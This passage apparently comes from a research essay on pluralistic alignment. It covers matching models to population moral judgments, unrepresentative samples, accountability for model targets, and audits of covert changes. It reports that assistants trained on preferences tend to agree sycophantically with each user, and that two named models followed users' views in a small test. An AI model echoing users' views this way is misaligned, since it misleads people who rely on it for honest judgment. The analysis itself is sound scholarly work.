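A match across users can also hide sycophancy. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) describes how assistants trained on people's preferences tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. If all 1,000 users state their own view of the cat case and the model agrees with each of them, its answers split 700 to 300. They match the population exactly by any measure of distance, yet no user has seen a view other than their own.

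Vishwarupe and colleagues judge pluralism by what happens within a conversation. In their view, a model should acknowledge that a view is one of several, point out where it conflicts with others, and change its position only in response to reasons. In a small test on contested questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to follow the user's view and scored low on principled revision. The researchers accept that someone has to decide what counts as "principled", so their score still depends on whose standards are used. Based on their argument, any test of a tuned model could also repeat each dilemma with the user taking one side and then the other.

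### Whose opinions should count?

The value of matching a population's moral answers depends on who is in that population. Talat, Blix and colleagues noted in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that Reddit users are younger and more often male than the general population. Among the crowd workers who judged Delphi's source material, those whose backgrounds are known were mostly white and American. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes the same point about the people whose preferences developers use to train assistants.

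Suppose 80 per cent of people under 30 approve of an act, compared with 50 per cent of everyone else. If 70 per cent of a forum's users are under 30, the forum's approval rate would be 71 per cent. In a country where only 20 per cent of people are under 30, the rate would be 56 per cent. A model that matched the forum's rate exactly would overestimate the country's by 15 percentage points.

Researchers can correct for an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but only if they know which groups the respondents belong to, and most commenters on a forum don't disclose their age or gender. Reweighting also doesn't help when the forum's older users think differently from older people in general. A national sample avoids much of the problem, though a national average can still hide the differing views of a region or religious minority.

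Targets made from other models are the hardest to justify on grounds of accountability, because no group of people has a say in them. The consensus that Yuan and colleagues used is one such target, and it agreed with human judgments on deontology only slightly more often than chance. One can still defend it as a way of making models more consistent with one another.

Conitzer and colleagues would start with the stakeholders, meaning everyone the system will affect. If asking them all isn't feasible, developers could select a representative group, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let stakeholders elect representatives. Someone would need to speak for small children and animals.

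It can also be fair to weight stakeholders unequally. For judgments of harm, Tan and colleagues suggest that it may be better to ask the people most directly affected, partly because they tend to know more about the effects. When people seriously disagree, a developer might even give all the weight to the person with the strongest objection. If most annotators don't notice a form of discrimination, matching the model to all of them will reproduce the oversight.

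No population suits every purpose, but an operator can at least state which one the model is meant to match. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) includes this in its definition, which refers to a declared reference context. In research, the right population is the one under study. Choosing a population for a model that gives advice is a moral and political decision that can't be settled with survey data.

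### Who would notice a changed target?

Whoever chooses the target can influence many people's moral judgments at once. Sorensen and colleagues cite Krügel and colleagues (2023), among others, for the claim that language models often give confident but inconsistent advice, and that this advice affects users' later judgments. With tuned embeddings, someone can change the advice just by supplying new vectors, which nobody can reliably interpret.

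Sampling makes such a change especially hard to detect. Suppose an operator quietly lowers the target for the cat case from 70 to 55 per cent. Of a million users who ask about it, about 150,000 fewer will be told "acceptable", but no individual can tell, because both verdicts were possible before. An auditor who knows the original figure would have to ask the model about 80 times to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the change. If the model's replies stated the split instead, one question would be enough, because anyone could compare the 55 per cent with the published survey.

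Talat and colleagues raise a related worry about responsibility. A model trained on a crowd's judgments seems to represent those people's views, but none of them agreed to its new verdicts or can correct them, and the company that runs the model can attribute the verdicts to the crowd. Talat and colleagues note that some legal systems, including the European Union's, give people a right to challenge automated decisions that affect them. That right is hard to use if the moral judgment is hidden inside a larger system.

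One argument for matching a population is that every model already has a target, even if it is only its developer's preferences, and a named population with published data is easier to check. This argument holds only if the operator publishes the survey, the method of combining the answers and the date of each change. Otherwise, the operator can claim the authority of a population without being accountable.

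Publishing the method creates a smaller problem, because respondents who know their answers will set a model's advice have a reason to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of three people whose honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6, which average 5. If the first person reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, closer to the 3 that person wanted. The median stays at 6. A target based on medians would therefore resist this tactic, but it would discard the disagreement that matching is supposed to preserve.

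Alternatively, the public can debate written principles before the developer sets a target. Collective Constitutional AI trains a model on principles gathered this way. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, the resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on standard tests.
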